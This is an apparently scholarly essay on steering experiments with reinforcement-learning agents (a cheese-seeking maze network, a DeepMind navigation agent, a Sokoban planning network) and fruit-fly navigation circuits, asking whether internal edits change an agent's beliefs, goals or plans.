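The closest we have to a success rate with the cheese present is a guess. A reader of the blog post by Mini and colleagues asked how often they could send the agent to the top left or bottom right of the largest mazes while leaving the cheese in the top right. The reply gave estimates of 50% for the top left and 14% for the bottom right, but said nobody had run the statistics.

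Some of the team's observations are evidence against a goal edit. In one variation, Mini and colleagues replaced all the values in channel 55, which erased the real cheese from that channel as well as adding the phantom. The agent went to the phantom about as reliably as it had after the original edit but was slightly less attracted to the real cheese, so the real cheese must still have attracted it somewhat after the original edit. If that edit had simply replaced the goal of getting cheese with the goal of reaching a square, the real cheese should not have attracted the agent at all.

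When the edit targets a square far from the route to the top-right corner, the agent often goes towards the corner instead, just as it often ignores real cheese far from the corner. We would expect this if the edit makes the network respond as though there were cheese on the square. But a goal edit could produce the same pattern if the new goal had to compete with the old tendency to go to the corner, so the evidence isn't conclusive.

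### After the agent arrives

Training episodes ended when the agent reached the cheese, so it never learned what to do at a target without cheese. When the edited agent reaches an empty square, the episode continues and channel 55 still signals cheese on that square.

Mini and colleagues do not report, in the paper or its appendices, what the agent did after it arrived. The last action their path score counts is the one that takes the agent to the target. The one exception is when the target is the agent's starting square. The score is then the probability of doing nothing, which treats staying still as success but doesn't measure what an agent does after walking to a square and finding no cheese.

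A record of what the agent did next might not have helped much. An agent without memory can't tell which squares it has already checked, so it can't search them one by one, as the empty-arrival test expects an agent with a false belief to do. If it wandered off, the edit would still draw it back, so a belief edit and a salience edit could both keep it near the phantom cheese.

If the steered agent stayed on the empty square, that would also be hard to interpret, because the agent sometimes settles on an empty square without being steered. Turner, who supervised the project, shows a maze in which the unedited agent's most likely moves all lead to a dead end that has no cheese and isn't the top-right corner. An edited agent that stayed on the square it was steered to might be staying for the same reason the unedited agent settles in that dead end.

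A comment on the blog post by Mini and colleagues raises a similar problem about the agent's supposed goal of going to the top-right corner: "Go to the top right 5x5… and then what?" In the version they studied, the cheese could be on any free square in that corner, so reaching the corner didn't guarantee a reward. The agent must have learned more than to go there, because by the end of training it found the cheese in almost every episode.

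Recent work on what such agents learn to pursue has the same limitation. In *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, Brown and Young (2026) trained more than 100 agents to find objects of a particular shape and colour, then put each agent in mazes with two objects and recorded which one it reached first. The agents were fairly consistent. Brown and Young gave each object a single score, and about 90% of the time they could use these scores to predict which of two objects an agent would choose more often. But each episode ended when the agent reached an object, in both training and testing, so the scores can't show what an agent would do if it arrived and the object was missing. The navigation agent in the next section is more useful for that question because its training continued after it arrived.

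### Motivation or perception

Mini and colleagues describe the edited channels as "goal representations" and part of the network's "internal motivational API". (An API is a set of controls one program can use to operate another.) Their experiments with the cheese vector, the difference between the network's activations with and without cheese, seem to fit a perceptual interpretation better.

Subtracting the vector reduced the median probability that the agent would turn towards the cheese at the decision square from 0.81 to 0.03 across 100 mazes. This could mean that the agent no longer wanted cheese or that it no longer registered the cheese. General damage to the network is an unlikely explanation, because random changes of a similar size made the agent's movements incoherent.

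Adding the vector had almost no effect. If the vector represented how much the agent wanted cheese, adding it should have made the agent seek cheese more often, especially since there were many mazes where it went to the corner instead. One member of the team suggested that subtracting the vector signals to the network that there is nothing to see at that location, while adding it signals that there is definitely cheese there, which makes no difference if the network has already registered the cheese.

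This also explains why the +5.5 edit works when adding the cheese vector doesn't. The vector adds a signal where there is already cheese, while the +5.5 edit adds one where there isn't any.

If a vector from one maze encoded a general desire for cheese, it should work in another maze wherever the cheese is. Mini and colleagues found that it worked only if the cheese in the second maze was within about two squares of its position in the first. It worked in a maze with different walls but cheese in the same place. These results also support the perceptual reading, suggesting that the vector encodes "cheese here".

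The most direct comparison is between subtracting the cheese vector and removing the cheese from the maze. If *c* is the activations with cheese and *n* is the activations without it, the cheese vector is *c* − *n*. At the starting square, where the team computed the vector, subtracting it gives *c* − (*c* − *n*) = *n*, so the agent must behave as if there were no cheese. Once the agent moves, the activations change and the subtraction no longer cancels exactly. Even so, in some mazes the agent behaved almost identically throughout whether the team removed the cheese or subtracted the vector. In a few others it behaved differently, and Mini and colleagues conclude that hiding the cheese is "an important approximation" but doesn't fully explain what the vector does.

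Turner also tried the cheese vector on the other versions of the agent. Subtracting it worked on every version that ever went out of its way for cheese, though the result for *n* = 2 was ambiguous.

Turner also made a "top-right vector" by comparing a maze with an open path to the extreme top-right corner to the same maze without that path. Adding this vector drew the agent to the corner, but subtracting it had almost no effect. The team suggested that the vector raises the priority of going to the corner, but because the two mazes differ in what the agent can see, the vector might equally make the network detect an opening that isn't there.

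The team talked about motivation because different cheese-tracking channels affect behaviour differently. Editing channel 88 has much the same effect as editing channel 55, while channel 42 seems to matter only in certain parts of the maze. In a reply on the blog post, one of the team described each channel as a "perceptual gate" to a slightly different cheese-pursuing computation. On this account, the edit gives the agent a false perception without changing the computations that pursue cheese, which makes it a belief edit or a salience edit in the terms used here.

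It is harder to say whether the +5.5 edit changed the agent's belief or its goal, because registering cheese at a location and being drawn there may be the same process in this agent. The visual closeness of real cheese seems to affect its choices, and it can't keep a belief about the cheese from one step to the next. The edit probably works through that process, but the experiments don't show whether the process counts as a belief.

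### Channels that push the agent up or right

A reader of the blog post by Mini and colleagues proposed a way to find where in the network perception ends. Subtracting the cheese from the input image would make the agent behave as if there were no cheese. The reader expected the same subtraction to work at later layers as long as the network was still mostly decoding the image, and to stop working once the network had begun to plan the agent's moves.

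A later analysis of the same network compared activations in the last convolutional layer, close to the output, on two mazes that differed by a single wall. That wall changed whether the agent had to go up or right to reach the cheese. Channel 121's activations were very different in the two mazes. High total activation in this channel meant "go up", and high total activation in channel 73 meant "go right".

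When the cheese was in the top-right region used in training, a high total in channel 121 almost always meant that the route to the cheese led up. When the cheese was elsewhere, the agent still went up in about 95% of the mazes with a high total, but this usually took it away from the cheese. Similarly, when the cheese was outside the training region and channel 73 had a high total, the agent went right 98% of the time, although the cheese was in that direction only a third of the time.

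Setting all of channel 121 to zero tested whether the channel caused these movements. In 1,000 mazes with cheese in the bottom-right corner, where going up is rarely useful, this edit raised the agent's rate of finding the cheese from 40% to 52%.

This edit removed a push in one direction, though an observer who saw only the agent's path might say that it had restored the agent's desire for cheese or corrected its belief about where the cheese was. The same channel sends the agent up whether the route leads to the cheese or to the corner, so it doesn't separate the agent's target from its next move. Editing it is closer to triggering a movement than to changing a belief or a goal.

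### An agent with several targets

*How does an agent with multiple goals choose a target*, a summary of a master's thesis at the University of Cape Town, extends the maze study to a game with several targets. The agent has to collect blue, green and red keys in that order, opening a lock with each, before it can reach a gem. In a maze without locks, it could go straight to any target, but it still took the blue key first 93% of the time.

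In this network, the same channels responded to all the objects, at different strengths. Adding 4.8 to every activation in one layer made the agent take the green key first in 94% of runs, although the blue key was also available. Subtracting 5.8 made it take the red key first in 52%.

The thesis bases its explanation of the switch from the blue key to the green one on how the activations change during a normal game. Regions that the agent still has to visit have strongly negative activations, which rise towards zero as it collects the objects there. Adding a positive number to every activation makes the layer resemble its state later in the game, after the agent has collected the blue key. On that explanation, the agent goes for the green key because the network represents the blue one as already collected. This is more like a false belief about its progress than a change of goal.

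The thesis has no firm explanation of why subtracting sends the agent to the red key. It also warns that the edits may work through a different mechanism from the one the network normally uses to choose a target.

This agent would suit the empty-arrival test better than the cheese-seeking one because collecting a key doesn't end the game. It has learned to collect an object and then head for the next one. But in the steering experiments, every path ended at an object, so the agent never arrived at an empty place.

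## The navigation agent that circled an absent goal

In *Vector-based navigation using grid-like representations in artificial agents* (2018), Banino, Barry and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind trained an agent to find an unmarked goal in a simulated arena. In one run, they replaced its record of the goal's location with a record of a place that had no goal. The agent went straight to that place and circled it. They wanted to show that such a record was enough to send the agent anywhere in the arena, but the run also amounts to an empty-arrival test.

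### How the agent finds its way back

The arena is a square with sides of 2.5 metres, which the agent sees from ground level. Nothing marks the goal, so the agent has to explore to find it. When the agent reaches the goal, it receives 10 points and reappears at a random spot. The goal stays in place for the whole episode, which lasts 5,400 steps, or about 90 seconds, so the agent can return for more points. The agent scored an average of 289 points per episode, which is about 29 arrivals.

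One network estimates the agent's location from its speed, its turns and occasional visual cues, and the network's activity serves as a code for that location. Whenever the agent reaches the goal, the system stores a copy of the current code. A second network, the controller, chooses the agent's actions. At each step it receives the current code, the stored code, the camera image, the previous action and the last reward. The controller is recurrent, so it also has its own memory.

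The agent relies heavily on the stored code. Agents trained without it averaged only 123 points. Banino and colleagues could also read the distance and direction of the goal from the controller's activity, which suggests that the controller compares the two codes to choose a direction.

The researchers froze a trained agent's parameters and let it run for 5,400 steps. After its sixth arrival at the real goal, they replaced the stored code with the code from a random point the agent had visited. At its average rate, the agent would have made that arrival about a fifth of the way through the run, leaving roughly a minute to see what it did next. It took a direct path to the new location and circled there. Since the agent starts from a random spot after each arrival, it is unlikely to have reached the location by repeating a fixed sequence of movements.

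### Rats and the missing platform

Banino and colleagues compare the circling to the behaviour of rats in the Morris water maze, where a rat swims in a round pool of cloudy water until it finds a platform hidden just below the surface. The rat has to remember the platform's position relative to landmarks around the room. To test its memory, the experimenter runs a *probe trial*, removing the platform and letting the rat swim for 60 seconds. Morris (2008), in *Morris water maze*, says that a well-trained rat typically swims to the correct quarter of the pool, crosses the platform's old site repeatedly, and then starts to search elsewhere.

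There are good reasons to call this searching. The rat wants to get out of the water, and the old site is no use to it without the platform. It also eventually gives up on the site, which would be odd if its goal were to be there.

Another reason comes from an experiment Morris recounts. Researchers trained rats and then temporarily inactivated the hippocampus, a brain area important for spatial memory. The rats still searched small areas closely, but in the wrong parts of the pool, because they had kept the habit of searching but no longer knew where to search. Similarly, after the swap, the DeepMind agent had the same controller as before but was using a wrong location.

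The comparison is weakest on leaving, because rats leave the old site and Banino and colleagues don't report whether the agent did. Researchers who study rats routinely measure how strongly a rat favours the old site. In an experiment that Morris describes in *Spatial memory*, 20 rats had to learn a new platform position each day. The researchers marked out eight equal zones in the pool and measured how much of the rats' time in those zones was spent in the correct one, where chance would give 12.5%. When the probe trial came 15 seconds after a rat had first found the platform, the figure was 36%, so even with a fresh memory the rats spent most of that time in the wrong zones. After 24 hours it was 15.7%, statistically indistinguishable from chance.

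How long a rat persists also depends on its training. In *Spatial memory* and in *From Rapid Place Learning to Behavioral Performance* (2009), the platform rose back into place at the end of a 60-second probe trial, which rewarded rats that had kept searching near the right spot. A rat's persistence therefore reflects both how sure it is of the place and what it has learned about the value of persisting.

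Circling can also have little to do with remembering a particular place. In a pilot experiment in *Intact spatial learning in Fmr1–/y, Syngap1+/–, and Grin2b+/– rat models* (2026), rats in probe trials swam around the pool at about the platform's distance from the wall. A rat can do this without knowing which side of the pool the platform was on. Liu and Borisyuk (2023), in *Investigating Navigation Strategies in the Morris Water Maze through Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found the same strategy in many of the artificial agents they trained in a simulated water maze. These agents circled the arena on a path likely to reach the platform eventually.

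The DeepMind agent doesn't seem to have been doing this, because it headed directly for one spot and circled it, not the whole arena.

### Circling without searching

A more serious alternative is that the agent circled because it had nowhere left to go. Le Moël, Stone and colleagues (2019), in *The Central Complex as a Potential Substrate for Vector Based Navigation*, simulated an insect whose steering works in a similar way but is simple enough to follow. The insect keeps a running record *p* of its position relative to its nest. When it finds food, it stores a copy *m* of that record. To return to the food, it heads in the direction of

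*m* − *p*.

As the insect approaches the food site, this difference shrinks to zero and random noise determines the steering. The insect then drifts away from the site, the difference grows again, and the insect turns back. This looks like a search around the site, although the model has no search routine and the steering rule does not depend on whether there is food. Le Moël and colleagues also ran the simulation with no food site and let the insect keep searching for 10,000 steps.

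Other models do have a dedicated search routine. The simulated insect in *A Neurocomputational Model of Goal-Directed Navigation in Insect-Inspired Artificial Agents* (2017), for example, has a separate component for random search. An observer who sees only the loops can't easily tell whether the model that produced them has such a routine.

The DeepMind controller may have learned something similar to the *m* − *p* rule, though nobody programmed it to. If so, errors in the agent's estimate of its own position could produce loops. The average error was 12 cm after 15 seconds of movement. When the agent is a metre from its destination, a sideways error of 12 cm turns its heading by only about 7 degrees. At a distance of 12 cm, the same error turns it by 45 degrees, and closer still the agent may head directly away from its destination. Loops about as wide as the position error would therefore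 be weak evidence that the agent was searching, but much wider loops would be harder to explain without some form of search. Banino and colleagues don't report the size of the loops.

The agent's controls make the circling even harder to interpret. Banino and colleagues describe six actions, all of which turn or move the agent, so an agent whose new goal was to be at the phantom target couldn't choose to stand still there. It could turn on the spot, but moving in small circles might be the closest it had learned to come to staying put.

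### What the stored code means to the controller

The best evidence that the swap changed a belief is how the stored code is normally produced. The system writes it only when the agent reaches the goal, and leaves it at zero until the first arrival, so the code records where the agent last found reward. The swap falsified that record but did not change the controller's parameters, including whatever in them makes the agent pursue reward.

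The code could also work as an instruction to go to a place. In training, the place where the agent had last found reward was always the place it should go next, so the controller never had to distinguish the two. The code may be both a report of where the reward was and an instruction to go there, much as the honeybee's dance both reports where food is and directs other bees to it.

Arriving at an empty place does not correct the stored code, because the code normally changes only when the agent reaches the goal. The swap was also a sustained edit, since the controller received the false code at every step. The controller could still have used its own memory to detect that it kept finding nothing, and could then have disregarded the code.

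But training gave it little reason to learn to do that. The goal never moved during an episode, so the stored code was always right, apart from small errors. If the agent reached the place and found no reward, it must have been slightly off, and the best response was to keep looking nearby. In the five-box example, this would be like starting with a probability of 1 for box 4, which stays at 1 however many times the box turns out to be empty. An agent with such a fixed false belief could circle the empty spot until the episode ended and still want only the reward.

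The belief reading therefore seems more plausible than the goal reading, mainly because of what the stored code records. The circling adds little support, since a search, a simple steering rule or a goal of being at that spot could each produce it.

### What the run left unmeasured

Banino and colleagues report the direct path and the circling, and plot an example trajectory, but they give no figures for how long the agent stayed or how the size of its loops changed. Widening loops would suggest that the agent was searching, because they would take it over new ground. Desert ants search this way when they fail to find their nest. Loops of constant size would be less informative, because a searching agent might also stay close if it had learned to expect only small errors.

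It would also help to know whether the agent went back to the real goal. It had been there six times before the swap, and its controller might have retained some memory of the location. If the agent gave up on the absent goal and headed for the real one, it would be hard to describe it as having a new goal. A failure to return would be weaker evidence, since an agent that can always rely on a stored code may never learn to remember the goal in any other way.

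The run can't show what the agent would do if it saw the real goal, because the goal in this arena is invisible. In the same study, agents of the same design learned to navigate two multi-room mazes where a visible object marks the goal. Swapping the stored code there would send the agent towards an empty room, possibly past the real goal. That would be a visible-target test, but Banino and colleagues describe the swap only for the square arena.

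### Later agents that can forget a goal

No replication of the swap seems to have been published. Banino and colleagues said they couldn't release the agent's code because it relied on proprietary components, though they described the agent in enough detail for others to rebuild it. *Emergent spatial goals in an integrative model of the insect central complex* (2023), however, reproduces the navigation by stored vectors from Le Moël's model in a new model of the insect brain.

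The later agent most similar to DeepMind's is in Kumar, Tan and colleagues (2021), *One-shot learning of paired association navigation with biologically plausible schemas*. One of their agents receives a stored code for the place where it last found reward, an arrangement they compare to that of Banino and colleagues. They also test their agents in 60-second probe trials with no reward, even at the correct location. The agents' memory of that location is accurate in these trials, and none of the eight simulations gives an agent a false memory.

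It can be hard to tell from the scores in probe trials of this kind whether an agent is searching for the goal or is merely drawn to its location. *A nonlinear hidden layer enables actor-critic agents to learn multiple paired association* (2021), for example, measures how long each agent spends near the reward location, so an agent that searches the area can get the same score as one that hovers there.

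Another of Kumar and colleagues' agents is more promising because it can lose a stored location. It stores the goal's coordinates and a number indicating how well it recalls them. If that number falls below 0.6, the stored location stops influencing its movements. In one version, the system deletes the coordinates when a trial ends without reward, an idea from an agent Foster and colleagues designed in 2000. In another, the connections that hold the memory weaken, either at once or gradually.

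An experimenter could make a released edit by planting a false location in such an agent and then leaving its memory alone. The version that deletes the coordinates does so only when the trial ends, so it would keep the false location throughout the visit. The version with gradual weakening might leave the false location partway through, but its memory fades with use whether or not the agent has found the place empty. To show that the empty place made the difference, the experimenter would also need a run in which the agent recalls the false location for just as long but can't get there to check.

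## The Sokoban agent whose plans were edited

The maze agent remembers nothing between steps, and the DeepMind agent did not correct its stored location after arriving at an empty place. But a network trained on the puzzle game Sokoban carries a plan from one step to the next and revises it along the way. Researchers can therefore edit the plan, stop intervening, and see whether the network keeps the change.

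In Sokoban, the player pushes four boxes onto four target squares in a small walled grid. The player can't pull a box, so a box pushed into a corner stays there, and one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. The player can see the whole board at all times.

The network is a Deep Repeated ConvLSTM (DRC), a design that Guez and colleagues introduced in 2019. It learned by trial and error, without being programmed to plan, and received a large reward for solving a level, a small one for putting a box on a target and a small penalty for every step. It has three layers of 32 channels, and each channel is laid out like the board, so every square has a number at the matching position in each channel. Before each move, the network runs through the three layers three times, each time combining the numbers it has stored with an encoding of the current board.

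### Reading the plan

In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) tested whether the network plans by training linear probes on it, which are simple classifiers that predict something from a weighted sum of activations. One probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next step onto a given square, and another predicted the direction in which it would next push a box off that square. Both could also predict "never".

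Each probe received only the 32 activations at one square of one layer and had just 160 parameters, too few to compute much. The probes still predicted the moves far better than similar probes that received the board instead of the network's activations, so the network must have done most of the computation behind these predictions.

The answers for the whole board usually form routes from boxes to targets. When the researchers made the agent stand still for the first five steps, the routes more accurately predicted what it did later.

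### Imposing a longer route

Bush and colleagues then tried to change the plan. They designed 25 levels in which the agent could reach the boxes by a short path or a long one, and made 200 levels from them by rotation and reflection. Without any edit, the agent took the short path. The edit had two parts:

- On every square of the short path, the researchers added the probe's vector for "never" to the activations. They repeated this at every step until the level ended.
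- On the first square of the long path, they added the vector for the direction in which the agent would enter it. They repeated this only until the agent stepped onto the square.

In another 200 levels, the researchers used the box probe in the same way to try to make the agent push a box along a longer route. An edit counted as a success only if the agent solved the level by that route. For comparison, they also used vectors of similar size from untrained probes.

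| Layer edited | Agent takes the long path | Same, untrained probe | Box takes the long route | Same, untrained probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

These results suggest a fifth explanation for a steered agent's walk, a *plan edit*, which changes how the agent reaches its goal but not the goal. The agent still put every box on a target, so it hadn't lost its goal. It also found its way around the walls, so it must have kept most of its information about the board.

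The edit may have changed one belief, though. The agent never steps onto a wall, so the "never" vector could partly mean "there is a wall here". An agent that wrongly believed the short path was blocked would also take the longer one. When the researchers left out the "never" vectors, the edits worked less often, and the drop was much larger for the agent's path than for the box's route.

A third set of levels avoids this problem because the researchers added only directions. Each level had a box next to the entrance of a corridor, and the unedited agent failed all 200 because it pushed the box into the entrance and blocked its way. Adding one or two directions to its plan, until the box moved, let it solve levels it otherwise failed. An edit that replaced the agent's goal would be unlikely to help it achieve the old one.

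### What happens when the edit stops

The "never" vectors were a sustained edit, so the experiments on the longer routes can't show whether the network would have kept the imposed plan by itself. In *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) edited a DRC they had trained and observed what happened after they stopped. When the imposed plan was poor, the network usually found a better one and followed it. In one nearly empty level, they dictated the direction of a box for four steps, and the agent complied. On the fifth step, with the edit gone, the network found a shorter route and abandoned the imposed one.

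In another level, the agent had two equally good paths. Without an edit, it went three steps to the right, came back and went left. An edit on the first step alone was enough to make it take either path without turning back.

Taufeeque and colleagues suggest that the network may have dropped the bad plans because its old plan survived in part and took over again, rather than because it saw the board. They had edited only the square that the box or the agent was on at the time, so the network still held contradictory information about other squares.

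In a later experiment, reported in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025) wrote whole stretches of a plan into the network's memory. They used a level with two routes from a box to a target, one 13 squares long and the other 7. Before the first step, they wrote both routes into the network's starting state, each with two squares missing at the end, and made no further edits. The network completed both routes, kept the longer one and deleted the shorter. When they left three squares missing from the long route and two from the short one, the network kept the short route instead.

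The imposed plan survived after the edit was released, even though a shorter route was visible on the board the whole time. The longer route was still consistent with the board, since it also led to the target. The network seems to settle on whichever route connects first, and it usually finds short routes only because they take less time to complete. This result comes from a single level.

Bush and colleagues tested the agent's own plans by changing the board partway through a level. When they added a wall across a planned route, the agent found another route in all five of their examples. When they removed a wall to open a shorter route, it switched in only three of five. The researchers suggest that the agent may treat some routes as complete and stop searching. If so, evidence that a plan is impossible will change the agent's course more reliably than evidence of a better plan.

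### How a wall removes a plan

Taufeeque and colleagues also worked out how the network drops an impossible route. In the 2025 paper, they inspected all 96 channels by hand and found that 59 of them hold the plan directly, so it can be read without a probe. They call these *path channels*. In a "box right" channel, for example, a high value on a square means the agent will push a box on that square to the right. Of the path channels, 20 describe the movements of boxes, 10 describe the agent's movements, and 29 combine several directions. Some cover roughly the next ten steps, and others extend further ahead.

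To test these labels, Taufeeque and colleagues took 10,000 moves from ordinary levels and edited the channels to make the agent take a different action from the one it was about to take. They counted an edit as a success if the agent took any of the alternative actions they targeted. They succeeded 88.1% of the time when they edited the box and agent channels together, 86.3% with the box channels alone and 53.2% with the agent channels alone. The last figure is low partly because the agent channels affect the next move only when the agent isn't pushing a box, and the test included moves when it was.

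These scores measure a single move, not how often the agent would follow an imposed route to the end. Editing the channels that hold only the next move scored higher, at about 99%, but that is close to triggering a movement, like editing the maze network's "go up" channel.

The network builds its routes with *kernels*, small grids of weights that it applies at every square. A kernel calculates a square's new value from the old values of that square and its neighbours. In the "box right" channel, one kernel passes a high value to the next square to the right, where the box would be after the push. Another passes it to the left, so routes grow backwards from the targets as well as forwards from the boxes. Other kernels let routes turn corners, but their weights are smaller, so routes tend to stay straight where possible.

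At an obstacle, the network puts negative values in the path channels. The kernels pass these along the route just as they pass positive values, but each square lowers the value of the one before it. The route weakens, starting at the blocked end, and another can replace it.

Taufeeque and colleagues traced this process in a large level. A route growing backwards from the target went straight on at a junction, hit a wall, turned, and hit another wall. Negative values then spread back from the second wall and weakened the route at the junction. The other branch grew and joined a route coming from the box. When the researchers made the negative values near the second wall positive, the network drew its route straight through the wall.

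They then searched 512 levels for moments when part of a plan lost more than half its strength in one step, just after a neighbouring square had turned negative. Making the negative value positive prevented the loss in 85.1% of cases in the long-term channels and 48.9% in the short-term ones. The second figure is probably lower because negative values in the short-term channels also have other functions, such as helping the network choose between competing routes.

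A fact about the board can therefore remove a plan through a known mechanism, which makes the visible-target test harder to interpret. If a steered agent turns away from a phantom target once the edit stops, it may have corrected a false belief about the target, or it may have registered the target correctly all along and dropped a bad plan. The agent's path would look the same in both cases, so telling them apart requires knowing where the network registers the target.

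### Editing the location of a target

The DRC makes that possible because it has separate channels for objects on the board. Taufeeque and colleagues list eight such channels, most of which mainly mark the targets. In the 2024 study, they also found a channel that identifies target squares with an F1 score of 97.8%. The F1 score penalises both missed targets and false alarms. In the later paper, they list weaker negative values in that channel on squares that boxes will cross, so editing it might also disturb the agent's plan.

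An experimenter could use these channels to move a target inside the network while leaving the board alone. She would erase the real target from the channels, write in a phantom target on an empty square, and then release the edit. The real target is in view throughout, but releasing the edit works much like bringing it into view, because from then on the network's reading of the board can correct the false location. She could then watch both the target channels and the planned route:

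| Target channels after release | Planned route | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Return to the real target | Switches to the real target | The edit worked like a false belief, which the board corrected |
| Return to the real target | Still leads to the phantom | An old plan has survived, or the agent has a new goal |
| Keep the phantom | Still leads to the phantom | The false location resists the evidence, and could be a belief or a goal |
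| Keep the phantom | Switches to the real target | These channels don't control the route |

In the second case, adding a wall across the route would help show whether the agent has a new goal. If the route is only an old plan, the network should drop it and plan a route to the real target. If the agent has a new goal, the network should find another way to the phantom.

The target channels would probably recover quickly. Taufeeque and colleagues erased what the 37 non-path channels, including the eight object channels, had kept from the previous step, and let the network recalculate them. This reduced the share of levels solved by 10.5%. Doing the same to all 59 path channels reduced it by 57.6%, and doing it to 37 path channels chosen at random reduced it by 41.3%. The network therefore seems to rely much less on stored target locations than on its stored plan.

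A phantom target written in for one step might disappear before the network had planned a route to it. The experimenter may need to hold the edit for several steps, until a route to the phantom appears in the path channels. The location of the edit also matters, because the network carries two sets of numbers between steps, the *hidden state* and the *cell state*. When Taufeeque and colleagues replaced the cell state with its average at the start of each step, performance fell by 21%. When they did this to the hidden state, the network couldn't solve any levels. An edit to the cell state alone might therefore have little effect.

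The same experiment could include a version of the empty-arrival test, in which a box reaches the phantom target and the board shows that it isn't on a real one. If the network has registered the mistake, the agent should push the box off and take it to the real target. The phantom would have to be in an open part of the board, because the agent could never get the box out of a corner. Another channel marks boxes and targets that the agent still has to deal with, so the experimenter could also check whether that channel marks the box.

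No one seems to have published this experiment. In the nearest attempt, the 2024 study, Taufeeque and colleagues trained a probe to predict which target the agent would fill next, then used it to edit the network. The edit changed the agent's action as intended in only 4.6% of cases, or 13.2% when they counted the best of several attempts. But it selected one of the real targets rather than adding a false one, so it was closer to changing the order of the plan than to changing a belief about the board.

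The trained network and its code are public, and AI systems can already do much of this kind of work. In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (2026) gave a team of AI agents a trained Sokoban network and Bush and colleagues' question, but not their results. On average, the agents rediscovered 75.8% of Bush and colleagues' 11 main findings. They were better at reading plans with probes than at editing them, and the results Du and Chung describe don't include a released edit to a target's location.

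## Flies, ants and mice misled about where they are or where to go

The Sokoban network keeps its record of the targets separate from its plan, but no one seems to have moved a target in the record to see how this affected the plan. Experiments on fruit flies come closer to this test. A fly's brain has one signal for the direction the fly is facing and another for the direction it is trying to go, and researchers have altered each.

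### The fly's compass and its goal

In *Converting an allocentric goal into an egocentric steering signal*, Mussells Pires, Zhang and colleagues (2024) held flies in place on a ball floating on air, inside a screen showing a vertical blue bar. When a fly turned on the ball, the bar moved as a distant landmark such as the sun would. Flies in this setup often walk for hundreds of body lengths at a constant angle to the bar. Each fly picks its own angle, though nothing in particular lies in that direction.

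A ring of cells called EPG neurons works as a compass. One patch of the ring is active at a time, and it moves around the ring as the fly turns. The FC2 neurons also have a single active patch. When a fly walks steadily, it faces the way it wants to go, so both patches tend to follow the bar. Over whole recordings, the correlation with the bar's position was 0.88 for the EPG patch and 0.61 for the FC2 patch. These correlations don't show which signal is the compass and which is the goal.

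To separate them, the researchers made the bar jump by 90° and held it still for two seconds, as though something had spun the fly round. The EPG patch moved by about 90°, while the FC2 patch, on average, didn't measurably move. The fly then turned back to its old angle. The researchers analysed only trials in which it clearly did so, because they could assume that its goal had stayed the same only in those trials. This is close to what Smith's criterion requires, because seeing the bar in the wrong place changed the heading signal but not the goal signal, and the fly acted to restore its heading.

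Other work supports these labels. *A vector-based strategy for olfactory navigation in Drosophila*, a study of flies following the edge of an odour plume, found that the EPG patch stayed aligned with the fly's heading and was no larger when there was odour. The patch therefore seems to represent direction, not how attractive that direction is. *Drosophila maintain a consistent navigational goal angle for days to weeks* shows that goals can also last a long time, since flies kept the same angle after twelve hours without a visual cue.

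A third group of 24 cells, called PFL3, compares the two signals. Mussells Pires and colleagues model the firing rate of each cell as

*f*(cos(*H* − *H*₀) + *d* cos(*G* − *G*₀)).

*H* is the fly's heading and *G* is its goal direction. *H*₀ and *G*₀ are the heading and goal to which the cell responds most strongly, *d* is the strength of the goal input relative to the heading input, and *f* is a curve the researchers took from recordings of real cells. Some PFL3 cells promote right turns and the others left turns. A right-turn cell is most active when the fly faces to the left of its goal, and a left-turn cell when it faces to the right. The fly turns towards the side with more total activity.

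A simplified version shows why this works. Suppose that *f* just squares its input, and that *H*₀ and *G*₀ differ by the same angle φ in every cell, in opposite directions for the two sides. With angles measured clockwise, the average right-turn cell is then more active than the average left-turn cell by

2*d* sin φ sin(*G* − *H*).

This difference is zero when the fly faces its goal, positive when the goal is to the right and negative when it is to the left. The real *f* isn't a square, but the full model gives much the same sine curve. The difference is also zero when the fly faces directly away from its goal, which might leave it stuck. *Transforming a head direction signal into a goal-oriented steering command* (Westeinde, Kellogg and colleagues, 2024) describes another group of cells, PFL2, that link the compass to the walking system and strengthen turning in either direction when the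 fly faces away from its goal.

Mussells Pires and colleagues then moved the goal signal by using a laser to activate FC2 cells at one of two sites, chosen so that the two goals would be roughly opposite. The flies settled on a steady direction for each site, and the two directions differed by 166° on average.

Stimulating the same site sent different flies at different angles to the bar, so the laser didn't simply make the bar attractive. Flies also took longer to reach the new direction when they started further from it, so the laser didn't trigger a fixed turn either. Activating PFL3 cells on one side of the brain was more like triggering a movement, as the fly turned to that side on 92% of trials.

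The FC2 stimulation is the clearest goal edit so far in this survey of agents, partly because the fly isn't walking to a target that it could be wrong about. In another of the team's tasks, the direction corresponded to the source of the wind. Air blew from one side for 30 seconds, and the flies turned into it. After the air stopped and the bar jumped by 180°, they usually turned back to where the wind had been coming from. If the goal signal stores that direction, moving the signal would change the fly's memory of the wind as well as its goal, and the edit would be as ambiguous as swapping the DeepMind agent's stored code.

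### Two edits that produce the same turn

Rayshubskiy, Holtz and colleagues (2025), in *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila*, altered the compass instead. They used a puff of a chemical to activate PEN1 neurons, which signal to the EPG cells how fast the fly is turning. The compass then registered a turn that the fly hadn't made. The fly typically turned soon afterwards, usually in the direction that would bring the compass back by the shortest route. In 40% of trials, across four flies, the turn returned the active patch to where it had been before the puff.

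This return shows a fly acting on a false belief, though it is easy to misread as a fly correcting one. The fly had turned until its compass matched its goal, so it was now facing away from its original course.

The steering formula shows why an edit to either signal has this effect. Suppose a fly is facing 0° and its goal is also 0°. If an edit makes the compass read 90° to the right, then *G* − *H* is −90° and the fly turns left. If an edit moves the goal 90° to the left, *G* − *H* is again −90° and the fly makes the same turn. Both flies end up facing 90° to the left. The difference is inside the brain, and in what happens if a landmark then corrects the compass:

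| | Compass edited, then released | Goal edited |
|---|---|---|
| Real direction after the turn | 90° left | 90° left |
| Compass reading after the turn | 0° | 90° left |
| Goal signal | 0° | 90° left |
| A landmark corrects the compass | Turns back to 0° | Keeps going |

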